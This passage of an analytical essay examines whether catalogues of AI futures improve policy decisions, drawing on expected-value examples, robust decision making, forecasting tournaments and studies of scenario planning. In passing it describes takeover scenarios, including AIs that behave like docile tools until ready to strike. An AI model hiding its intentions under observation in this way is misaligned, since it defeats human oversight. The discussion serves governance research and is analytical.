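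Most endgame catalogues omit three practices that the intelligence methods encourage: writing down what would undermine each key assumption, agreeing on indicators for each future, and reviewing earlier editions for lessons, as the National Intelligence Council did before it began a new one. *60+ Possible Futures* has gained many entries, but adding entries doesn't show whether events have made the old ones more or less likely.

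A treaty that bans superintelligence shows how the first two habits could work. In Herrington's catalogue, a lasting ban would lead to No ASI. One assumption behind such a ban is that nobody can train a superintelligence without a data centre large enough for inspectors to find. An analyst would write this assumption down, along with an indicator that it no longer held, such as a small laboratory matching the best existing model with a hundredth of the computing power. If that happened, the signatories would know to change how they enforced the treaty while it was still in force. The appearance of an illegal superintelligence would be much clearer evidence that the ban had failed, but by then it might be too late to act.

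## When a classification of futures can change a decision

A classification of futures helps a decision-maker if the best action differs between categories and the decision-maker can learn something about which category is coming while there is still time to act. For example, signatories of a treaty against superintelligence could use a warning that small laboratories were catching up, because they could still change how they inspect. Most entries in a catalogue aren't linked to an action in this way. A classification can also help by exposing a weakness in a policy, even if nobody ever learns which category the world is in.

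### Light rules or strict licensing

A hypothetical government must choose between light rules for AI and strict licensing, under which nobody may train a powerful model without permission. Its catalogue has three cells. The probabilities and payoffs below are invented, and a higher payoff is better.

| Cell | Probability | Light rules | Strict licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalls | 50% | 10 | 6 |
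| AI becomes strong and people can control it | 30% | 6 | 8 |
| AI becomes strong and people cannot control it | 20% | −40 | 0 |

The expected value of a policy is the average of its payoffs, weighted by probability:

- Light rules: 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × (−40) = −1.2
- Strict licensing: 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.4

The government should choose licensing, although light rules would be better in the most likely cell, a stall. If it could learn in advance which cell would occur, it would choose light rules for a stall and licensing otherwise, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.4. Licensing alone has an expected value of 5.4, so perfect information is worth 7.4 − 5.4 = 2.0, and no forecast can be worth more than that to this government.

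All of that value comes from the boundary between a stall and strong AI. Licensing is the better policy in both of the strong cells, so a government that already expected strong AI would gain nothing here from learning whether people could control it. Splitting "AI stalls" into a stall caused by high costs and one caused by a shortage of data would also change nothing, provided that light rules were better in both parts. (In practice the split might still inflate people's estimates of a stall.)

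Real indicators are imperfect. With these payoffs, the government should switch to light rules only if it is more than about 81% sure that AI has stalled. Suppose it watches for a two-year pause in progress, which has an 80% chance of appearing if AI has stalled and a 10% chance if it hasn't. Seeing the pause raises the probability of a stall from 50% to 89%, so the government switches, and the indicator is worth about 0.7. If the pause instead had a 20% chance of appearing when AI had not stalled, seeing it would raise the probability only to 80%. The indicator would then be worth nothing, because even this large change in officials' beliefs would not change the policy.

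### A cell the government forgot

Now suppose the catalogue omits a future in which a faction captures the licensing authority and uses it to outlaw its rivals. Light rules pay 10 in that future, because they create no such authority, and licensing pays −60. If the new cell has a probability of 10%, the other three must shrink to nine tenths of their former size:

- Light rules: 0.9 × (−1.2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.08
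- Strict licensing: 0.9 × 5.4 + 0.1 × (−60) = −1.14

Light rules are now the better choice, and would be at any probability of capture above about 8.6%. The government could not have learned this from a residual class with a probability of 10%, because nobody can say how good the outcome of licensing would be under "something else".

Officials who see from the new cell how licensing can fail can also improve the policy by adding safeguards, such as licensing powers that lapse every five years and a court that can overrule the authority. Suppose this version scores 5 if AI stalls, 7 if it is strong and controllable, −2 if it is uncontrollable and −5 if someone captures the authority. Its expected value across the four cells is 3.28, higher than that of either original policy, although it is not the best in any single cell. Under the old list, its expected value was only 4.2, against 5.4 for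 plain licensing, so the government would have rejected the safeguards.

### What regulation is for in the five worlds

Aaronson and Barak suggest different actions for different worlds in their classification. For Futurama, they compare AI to drugs, which need trials before mass use, and to cryptography, where they think restricting ordinary citizens would do more harm than good. Governments might delay some releases but would put most of their effort into defence, for example by using AI to harden computer systems against hackers. If people knew that Singularia was coming, rules would be unnecessary, except perhaps rules to speed it up. In Paperclipalypse, anything short of a worldwide ban backed by military force might be futile. They suggest that one might want to concentrate on the other worlds "for methodological reasons alone", however likely Paperclipalypse is.

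This is partly right, because a cell cancels out of the comparison if every available policy does equally badly in it. In the three-cell example, suppose that licensing also had a payoff of −40 when people cannot control AI. Its expected value would fall to −2.6, and light rules would be the best choice. But licensing would be best again if it raised the payoff in that cell from −40 to anything above −33, which it could do by averting the disaster a little more than one time in six. Aaronson and Barak accept that ordinary rules might delay the end by a few years, and researchers might use those years to learn how to control AI.

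Aaronson and Barak's view of Singularia has a different weakness, because it assumes that people know which world is coming. In their account, Singularia and Paperclipalypse begin with the same kind of self-improving AI, and the AIs in Singularia may be kind because of careful design. A rule that made developers test their designs could therefore make Singularia more likely and Paperclipalypse less likely. They assign regulation this role for Futurama and AI-Dystopia, but not for Singularia and Paperclipalypse.

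People probably also couldn't tell the worlds apart in time. In one version of Paperclipalypse, the AIs behave like the docile tools of Futurama until they are ready to strike, so a government would see the same evidence in both worlds when it most needed to distinguish them.

### Has AI-Fizzle been ruled out?

AI-Fizzle should be the easiest of the five worlds to check. Aaronson and Barak described three versions of it in 2023: progress stops "fairly soon", AI costs too much to replace people in most jobs, and AI fizzles "by political fiat", as some people think nuclear power did.

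Progress continued over the next three years. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that AI has already transformed software development and cybersecurity, and that millions of people use it throughout their day. The office's earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), included a scenario called "AI Disappoints". No title in the new set suggests disappointment. Its slowest scenario, "Slow Burn", still has AI in wide use in 2030, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

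AI already does some skilled work that people used to do. For example, language models did the primary drafting of a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, while the researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

This evidence rules out an early technical stall, unless "fairly soon" can mean a decade or more. It weakens the version about costs but doesn't refute it, because that version concerns most jobs and the whole century. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues could not yet see AI's effects in aggregate economic statistics. Technical progress hardly counts against the political version, because governments could still stop AI, and alarming progress might give them a reason to.

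As a rough illustration, suppose that in 2023 someone gave each of the three versions of AI-Fizzle 10% and the other four worlds 70% between them. Suppose the progress since then had a 5% chance of happening under an early stall, 30% under the cost version, and 80% under the political version or any of the other four worlds. That person should now give AI-Fizzle 17% instead of 30%, with about 70% of that 17% on the political version. The advice for AI-Fizzle should change too, because regulation may hardly matter if AI fizzles by itself, but it causes the fizzle in the political version.

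Indicators can rule out only part of a cell in a classification, especially when the cell's description joins several causes with "or" and gives no date. A single dated claim, such as "No AI model released before 2030 does better on difficult tests than the best model of 2026", would be easier to rule out.

### Strategic parameters and European competition law

Planners can also sort futures by strategic parameters, the conditions that determine which policy works. Convergence Analysis takes the term from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas. Sorting futures this way meets the first half of the test by definition.

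The simplest schemes have one parameter. The economist Anton Korinek considered three dates for AGI: in about five years, in about 20 years, or not within the period that matters for planning. Anthropic considered three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Combining each date with each level of difficulty gives nine scenarios, which a person can reason through one by one. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for this kind of reasoning at about four to six parameters. It also notes that a parameter may be fixed for one actor and adjustable for another. For example, a small country cannot change American export controls, but the United States can.

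*Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios* (Hua and Belfield, 2023) asks whether the European Union's competition law would still work as AI advanced. It uses five variables, four with three values each and one with six, which give 486 possible combinations (3<sup>4</sup> × 6). It considers each variable separately, which leaves only 18 values to assess. A shorter version published on Verfassungsblog, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), has six variables.

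| Variable | Competition law works better if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI is less capable | Companies with very capable AI could hide a cartel from investigators |
| Speed | Progress is slow | A fine that arrives years late does not bring back rivals who have left the market |
| Scarcest input | Computing power is the bottleneck | Regulators can measure it, and transfer it to a competitor, more easily than data or talent |
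| Design | AI consists of many separate services | Regulators can monitor the services and split them into different companies |
| Number of developers | One developer dominates | Regulators can prove its market power more easily |
| Type of developer | The developer is a private company | A state body may be able to claim immunity |

Several of these variables could guide a regulator. For example, officials can observe which input is scarce, and this affects the remedy they should seek. If computing power is scarce, they can order a company to sell some of its data centres, but a similar order may not work for talent because the staff may leave.

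Considering the number of AI developers separately from other variables can be misleading. A single dominant company is easier to prosecute as long as the regulator remains stronger than the company. If the company also has very capable AI and the wealth to win over its regulators, its dominance may protect it from the law. Hua and Belfield recognise that concentrated power could weaken enforcement. But we would have to analyse these variables together to find out how capable AI must be before a monopoly becomes harder to control than a competitive market.

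Another method is to diagram how the parameters affect one another. Convergence Analysis describes a model by Clarke and colleagues with 26 parameters that influence the chance of an existential catastrophe, directly or through each other. A policy is represented as a change to one parameter, and the diagram shows how that change affects other parameters. But the diagram is useful only if its connections are right, and there has been no such catastrophe to check them against.

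### Theories of victory

A government may want a future to aim for as well as a list of dangers. Convergence Analysis tries to supply one with its theories of victory. It thinks working towards one outcome is easier than avoiding several. The strategy for reaching that outcome must be plausible and specify what someone should do, so being saved by an unforeseen technical barrier does not count.

Convergence Analysis sets a high standard for security because small risks accumulate. A constant 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe amounts to a 63% risk over a thousand years. Convergence Analysis discusses three candidates without choosing between them.

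| Theory of victory | Endgame | Strategy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Nobody develops AI beyond a set threshold | Countries agree to limit AI and control access to computing power | Each country has strong reasons to build advanced AI before its rivals do |
| AI Leviathan | A single well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, stops everyone else from building dangerous AI | The first developer imposes this order, or several developers agree to it | A mistake in the design could be permanent, and it is unclear whose interests the system would serve |
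| Defensive acceleration | Defensive uses of AI stay ahead of offensive ones | Governments fund defensive technology and discourage or ban offensive technology | People often cannot tell in advance which technologies will favour defence |

The history of nuclear weapons offers parallels to the first two. The physicist Edward Teller once favoured world government. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested in 1945 that the United States use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to disarm, by war if necessary. That option lasted only until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. A lead in AI might be even shorter, because thieves can copy a trained model. A theory of victory therefore needs a deadline for action, which a description of an endgame alone does not supply.

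The three theories also conflict in part, because somebody has to build an AI Leviathan and a moratorium would forbid that. Convergence Analysis says that the Leviathan is not worth building if the first such AI is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. But if both failures are equally bad and both successes equally good, the correct comparison is between the chance that the AI has *good* goals and the chance that the moratorium succeeds. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI has bad goals and a 20% chance that a moratorium succeeds. Under Convergence Analysis's rule, the Leviathan is not worth building, even though it would work 70% of the time and the moratorium only 20%.

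People who cannot make that comparison confidently may prefer actions that help several theories of victory at once. Convergence Analysis suggests raising public awareness of the risk and strengthening the organisations that govern AI. It also expects a sound theory of victory to be a set of conditional plans, such as one endgame if alignment proves easy and another if it proves hard. But such a plan works only if people find out how hard alignment is before they commit to an endgame.

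### Searching for the futures where a plan fails

Robust decision making, a method from RAND, starts with a plan instead of a list of futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as "running the analysis backward":

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
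3. They search the results for the conditions that the plan's failures have in common.
4. Everyone looks for changes that would prevent those failures, weighs the costs and repeats the process.

In 2007, RAND applied the method to a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as a failure if its cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. The cases represented different assumptions, not known probabilities, so this result does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

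The plan led to high costs when three things happened together: rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, the share of it that reached the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. Otherwise, the plan coped reasonably well. An analysis of one variable at a time, like Hua and Belfield's, would have missed the problem.

The analysts then kept the plan's early steps but added a review every five years, with corrections if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. This reduced the number of failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water reduced it to 25, and the agency chose this version without having to decide which climate forecast was right. Residents who doubted climate change could support the plan too, since it postponed some measures until there was evidence that the region needed them.

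A second case shows how much a decision can depend on one assumption. After the September 11 attacks, the American government agreed to cover insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, when Congress had to decide whether to renew the scheme, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the scheme Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND's analysts varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from none to all, along with 16 other uncertain quantities. They found that the scheme saved taxpayers money across most of that range, and that almost any share above zero would have reversed the two agencies' answer. Like the imaginary government with three cells, the agencies had left out the futures that mattered most to the decision.

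Robust decision making can have the same fault, because it tests a plan only in futures that its model can produce. Analysts often compare policies without probabilities by using regret, the gap between how well a policy does in a given future and how well the best policy would have done there. A cautious decision-maker picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

| Policy | Worst regret with three cells | Worst regret with the captured authority added |
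|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 40 | 40 |
| Strict licensing | 4 | 70 |
| Licensing with safeguards | 5 | 15 |

Under this rule, the best choice is strict licensing with the original three cells, but licensing with safeguards once the missing cell is added. An incomplete list can therefore change the decision even when the rule uses no probabilities and so isn't affected by bad forecasts.

### A trial of the method on AI crises

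In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to what governments would need in an AI emergency. They started from four kinds of crisis: loss of control of AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each, they chose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for published scenarios that matched the combinations of answers. This gave them 28 scenarios. They then asked which capabilities, such as the power to shut down a deployed model, would help in each scenario.

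They ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. One counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without causing serious harm, another counts only those in which it would decide the outcome, and a third considers only existential scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules, so a government could begin with these before deciding how much risk it is willing to take. The exception was the second rule, under which mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models came first with 32%.

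The number of indispensable capabilities varied as much between scenarios of the same kind as between the four kinds. A planner may therefore learn less from classifying futures by labels such as "cyberattack" and "loss of control" than from classifying them by axes such as intent and concentration.

These results are tentative, since the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities and gave each rating at most twice. The ranking also depends on the choice of scenarios. Even if every scenario counts equally, adding ten more cyberattacks would favour whatever helps against cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues give an example from the United States, where 12 of 15 official planning scenarios concerned terrorism and skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They accept that their own library has the same effect, but reply that its declared axes at least let readers see where the bias may lie.

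### Triggers and conditional questions

Mengesha and colleagues' method identifies what a government should prepare, but not when. Sarma and colleagues address timing in their RAND report, where they recommend using forecasts of AGI to structure scenarios instead of searching for the best plan for one predicted date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way.

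They also recommend triggers for reassessment. Governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Different policies need different triggers. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for measurable changes in jobs and wages, but governments must start building the programmes earlier because that takes years. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

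Later in the report, Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are also hard to specify in advance, and people then disagree about whether AI has crossed them. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger leads to a review on a fixed date instead of a predetermined response. But a review can end in further delay, so a government that worries it will hesitate has a reason to commit to more than a review.

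Triggers also need to be informative, and many popular forecasting questions are not. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 specialists and skilled forecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions about possible signs of danger. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A question about an alarming event has little value if the event will almost certainly never happen. The best question, about large-scale deaths from AI and an ineffective response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value. None of the ten popular questions from forecasting sites reached 0.3%.

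The exact figures are not very reliable because they come from only eight forecasters. They also measure how much people would change their minds, not how much their decisions would improve, and the most informative sign in the study would appear after many people had died.

Sarma and colleagues' third recommendation is to ask conditional questions. A minister who knows only that the chance of disaster is 20% has little basis for choosing a policy. Knowing that the chance is 25% under light rules and 10% under licensing is more useful, because the difference is an estimate of licensing's effect. Conditional questions would also correct the main weakness in Aaronson and Barak's account of Singularia, because the answers would estimate how a rule changes the chance of each world.

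A conditional forecast, however, doesn't by itself show whether the condition causes the outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had first deprived many people of basic rights or services. A commenter was surprised, since such harm might frighten governments into action. The experts and the commenter could both be right, because the harm could be evidence that AI is dangerous and also prompt action that makes the world safer. Similarly, governments are most likely to adopt licensing when AI already looks dangerous, so disasters could be more common in futures with licensing even if licensing prevents some of them. A minister deciding whether to adopt licensing needs to ask what would happen if the government adopted it now, with everything else as it is.

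## Evidence on whether scenarios and catalogues improve decisions

The best-known catalogues of AI endgames appeared without any test of whether they improve people's decisions. Tegmark polled the public on his twelve scenarios, and while making his list Herrington noticed futures he had overlooked, but neither compared people who had used a catalogue with similar people who had not. The closest evidence comes from scenario planning in companies and public bodies, and from forecaster training.

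People usually argue for scenario planning with success stories. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how senior managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios while working out their strategy. One, "Brave New World", described a deregulated, globalised market and convinced them to invest in retail locations. A scenario can therefore influence a decision, but the story doesn't show that the decision was good, or that UPS would have decided differently without the scenario.

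### Organisations that use scenarios

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies that evaluate scenarios and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about them. Supporters say scenarios reduce overconfidence, widen the range of futures people consider, and help them notice early warnings. Only a handful of studies had tested these claims in a laboratory, and fewer had tested them in real organisations.

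One of the reviewers was Robert Lempert, who helped develop robust decision making at RAND. The review argues that scenarios are most useful for finding robust strategies, but it found no thorough retrospective study of whether organisations that used them this way had done better.

The review identified only one study that measured the effect of scenarios on organisations' performance. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that British water suppliers and IT consultancies that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. But Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that stronger companies may simply be more likely to use scenarios.

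A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies are profitable and that scenarios have no effect on profits. If 60% of the profitable companies and 20% of the others use scenarios, then 30 of the 40 companies that use them are profitable (75%), compared with 20 of the 60 that don't (33%). To rule this out, researchers would need to know how profitable each company was before it began to use scenarios, and how profits changed over the same period at similar companies that never used them.

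Scenario planning has not always improved perceptions either, though these are easier to measure than profits. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* found no significant change attributable to scenario planning in how agile participants thought their organisation was.

The European Environment Agency's review suggests two reasons why scenarios may disappoint. First, managers may reject a scenario that reveals a threat they cannot respond to. This matters for AI endgames because Aaronson and Barak think there may be little to do about Paperclipalypse. Second, many scenarios contain nothing surprising. A comparison of 22 scenario studies found surprises or sharp breaks in only 11, and in none of the studies that relied on computer models.

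Later work is a little more favourable. Gökmen (2022), in *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry*, combined the published research and found evidence for several of the benefits planners hope for. He also found that scenario planning had undesirable effects on some users, and concluded that it may not suit everyone or every situation. The evidence is weakest for the last step, turning scenarios into strategy. Oliver (2023), in *Scenario Planning*, calls the evidence that organisations successfully put scenario work into practice "tenuous".

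### How scenarios change individual judgments

Researchers can test individuals more rigorously than companies, because they can decide who sees a scenario. However, the early experiments used students and produced conflicting results on whether scenarios make people more or less confident.

Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to give ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, so they were less confident than before. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology students for forecasts reaching 50 years ahead, for example of the world's population. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none.

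Even if Schoemaker is right, wider ranges are better only if the old ones were too narrow. A person's 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times out of ten, and widening ranges that already do so would make them worse.

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work through the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler claim that the story includes. For example, people may think "a cyberattack leads to a ban on superintelligence" is more likely than "there is a ban on superintelligence", although the first cannot happen without the second. A vivid story about an extreme outcome could then persuade people to widen their ranges of estimates to include it, in which case one bias would be correcting another.

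The evidence for this explanation has not held up well. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023), Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues report that they failed to reproduce Schoemaker's findings in a similar experiment, and that Phadnis and colleagues had not reproduced them either. Derbyshire and colleagues also note that Schoemaker did not assign his students to groups at random, and that some of his questions, such as how many medals a country would win at the next Olympics, had little to do with management.

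Meissner and Wulf (2013) randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one, or none. Scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They also led students to rate their own decisions as better, but this is weak evidence, because people who have just put effort into a method have a reason to think it helped.

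Phadnis and colleagues studied experts instead of students, in day-long workshops at three American transport organisations that were planning for the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners, and the organisations intended to use their advice. A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the organisation should make each investment on a list, such as a new rail line, and how sure they were. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios. In the morning, the experts discussed their own scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, they heard the results from the other scenarios. They answered the original questions again after each session.

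Scenarios led experts at a state transport department to change 55% of their judgments by the end of the day, and experts at an ocean port to change 70%. But the port experts' average confidence in their judgments hardly changed, going from 81.1% to 81.4%.

At a federal agency, the experts chose between four ways of funding each type of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later. The share of choices that favoured specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share that favoured the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%. This is the best sign that scenarios can lead people towards robust policies, which often depend on keeping options open.

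There was no control group, however, because the organisations wanted everyone's advice. Some of the change may have come from a day of conversation with other experts, or from answering the same questions twice. Nobody can yet say whether the new advice was better, because the investments are meant to last for decades.

The results from the morning session at the port are more worrying. When experts changed their judgments of investments that suited their scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. The method accounts for part of this link, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as suitable. But the scenarios were assigned at random, so an expert's scenario was no evidence of which future was coming. A scenario can give people a good reason to change their minds, for example by revealing a use for a rail line that nobody had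 considered. It can also make them plan for whichever future they heard about last, and someone who has read no AI scenario except *AI 2027* runs the same risk.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The largest experiment on scenarios had a control group and an objective measure of success. It was part of a tournament that a research agency of the American intelligence community began in 2011, in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment, which the winning team ran. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams.

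Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) adds that it covered best and worst cases and how to question assumptions, and that it closely resembled training that intelligence analysts already received. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

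Scenario training also included a warning against probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's researchers, had already found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who imagined more possible futures could give them a total probability above 100%. Picturing how a future could happen makes it seem more likely, but the futures exclude one another, so they cannot all become more likely. A reader who takes each endgame in a long catalogue seriously could easily make the same mistake.

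The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. For each possible answer, they took the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), squared it and added up the results. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 1.62 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions gives 0.5.

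Over the whole year, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still. The table shows scores at different stages of a question, averaged across the three ways of working.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

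Scenario training helped mainly in the first week, and its advantage had almost disappeared by the middle of a question. Probability training's advantage was about 0.06 in the first week and about 0.04 in the middle and at the end. This may be because imagining several futures is most useful when there is little news, and weighing the evidence well matters more later. The differences are small, so this pattern is only suggestive.

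Chang and colleagues analysed the same year and found no difference between the two kinds of training. Scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%. Their analysis included only the 384 people who had answered more than 30 questions, which may explain why their result differs. In both analyses, scenario training was better than no training, and a gain of 11% from 45 minutes of work is impressive.

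The later years of the tournament don't show which training is better. Mellers and colleagues write that they kept only the probability training in the second year, but Chang and colleagues write that the team merged the two kinds of training. The training improved scores by 6% to 12% in each of the four years.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could report which principles they had used. Forecasts based on comparison with similar past events had an average score of 0.17, where lower is better. Those based on thinking about wild cards and accidents, which is closer to scenario work, averaged 0.40, and the untrained group averaged 0.49. Forecasters chose when to use each principle, so some of the gap may exist because questions with good precedents are easier. Even so, the result is discouraging for forecasting AI endgames, because the principle with the best record needs precedents,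 and no endgame has yet occurred.

The tournament differed from using an endgame catalogue in other ways. Its questions stayed open for about three months on average, and the forecasters learned how well they had done. The organisers also supplied the possible answers, as in the four-tribes experiment with intelligence analysts, so participants did not have to work out whether any were missing.

Good forecasters can score badly on a question when a surprise happens. In one tournament, forecasters were asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often such events had happened, and sensibly went lower as the weeks passed. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored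 1.44 on this question, roughly the score for giving the event a 15% chance. Untrained people working alone did better, scoring 1.31, which is roughly the score for a 19% chance. A good method makes up for such a loss over dozens of other questions in a tournament, but humanity may get only one AI endgame.

### Whether the benefit lies in the process

Supporters of scenario planning can reply that these studies miss the benefit of making scenarios together, which requires people to explain their assumptions and listen to colleagues who disagree. Arie de Geus, a planner at Shell, described the aim as "changing minds, not making plans". The European Environment Agency largely agrees, concluding that benefits such as greater awareness and a fresh look at old assumptions often come more from developing scenarios than from the published results.

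The benefits of scenario planning are hard to measure. In 1977, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued that studying organisations in a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how they behave. Planners also adapt their methods to each client. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* quotes the researcher Thomas Chermack, who says this makes scenario planning difficult to study but adds that comparably complex fields have progressed.

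In *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, Frith and Tapinos (2020) try to deal with this complexity by asking how scenario planning works, for whom and in what circumstances. They borrow an example about security cameras in a car park. The cameras may frighten thieves away or remind drivers to lock their doors, and each effect depends on local conditions. A count of stolen cars would not show which had happened. Similarly, a workshop might succeed in one company because it exposed a hidden disagreement, and fail in another where everyone already agreed. This approach could help planners design better workshops, but it assumes that scenario planning can work, so it cannot replace a test of whether it does.

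Derbyshire and colleagues accept that scenario planning is a complex process but argue that experiments can still test it. They compare it to an illness with both social and biological causes. Doctors can test a drug, social support and the combination of the two, even if the combination has a larger effect than the two separate effects added together. If a workshop changes how a group thinks, the change should show up in what its members think afterwards. This answer is convincing, because a benefit that could not be detected in anyone's beliefs, choices or results would not be worth paying for.

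The argument that the benefit comes from the process of making scenarios also gives little support to catalogues of endgames, because most people who use a catalogue had no part in making it. If the argument is right, Herrington gained more from listing his twelve outcomes than his readers will from reading them. Frith and Tapinos explicitly exclude people who only read a report of someone else's scenarios. Readers can recover some of the benefit by doing part of the work themselves, such as writing their own list before looking at a published one. Tegmark's advice to answer his seven questions before and after reading has a similar purpose.

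### What a fair test would look like

Derbyshire and colleagues say that the best experiment would choose participants at random from the people who really make such decisions, so that the results apply to them, and then decide at random who uses scenarios, so that the groups are comparable. They don't think any study of scenario planning has done both. This may be unrealistic within one company, where managers who had used scenarios would talk to those who hadn't. As a practical ideal, they propose an experiment on a real scenario exercise in one company, repeated in several others.

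A fair test of endgame catalogues could adapt this design to officials who work on AI:

1. Researchers recruit teams from different departments and assign them at random to four groups. One group reads a catalogue, one builds its own, one receives probability training, and one spends the same amount of time on an ordinary briefing about AI.
2. Every team divides the same imaginary budget among measures such as inspections, safety research and help for displaced workers. It also forecasts events that will be settled within a year.
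3. Experts who have seen neither the catalogue nor the plans write a new set of futures. Judges who don't know which group a plan came from assess how well it would cope with each of them.
4. A year later, the researchers score the forecasts and look in official documents for changes to real policies and budgets.

Comparing the teams that used a catalogue with those given an ordinary briefing would show whether a catalogue helps more than spending the same time thinking about AI in another way. Comparing the teams that read a catalogue with those that built one would directly test the claim about process. Using new futures would make it possible to test the teams without waiting for a real endgame, and would reveal whether a team had prepared only for the futures on its list. The test would still be imperfect, because the experts who write the new futures may overlook the same possibilities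 that the catalogue omits.

The tournament's results give a rough idea of how many people this would take. In the first year, the average Brier scores of trained and untrained forecasters differed by 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.085 within each group. Researchers would need about 70 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Because team members influence one another, that number could double to 140 per group, or 28 teams of five. Four groups would then require 560 people. That is a lot of officials for one government, but several governments could share the work.

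The same standard applies to AI exercises that governments and companies already use. In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, participants act as governments and companies competing to develop advanced AI. If players say they understand the dangers of a race better, that is evidence of what they believe they learned. A changed budget would be stronger evidence that the game affected decisions, provided that departments that had not played did not make the same change. This comparison is especially important for AI because new models and incidents give governments other reasons to change their policies every few months.

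The British Government Office for Science offers its AI scenarios as a way to stress-test policy. To show that the scenarios work, officials would have to name a policy that failed in one of them, explain how they changed it, and later check whether the new version did better.

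## How catalogues frame public debate

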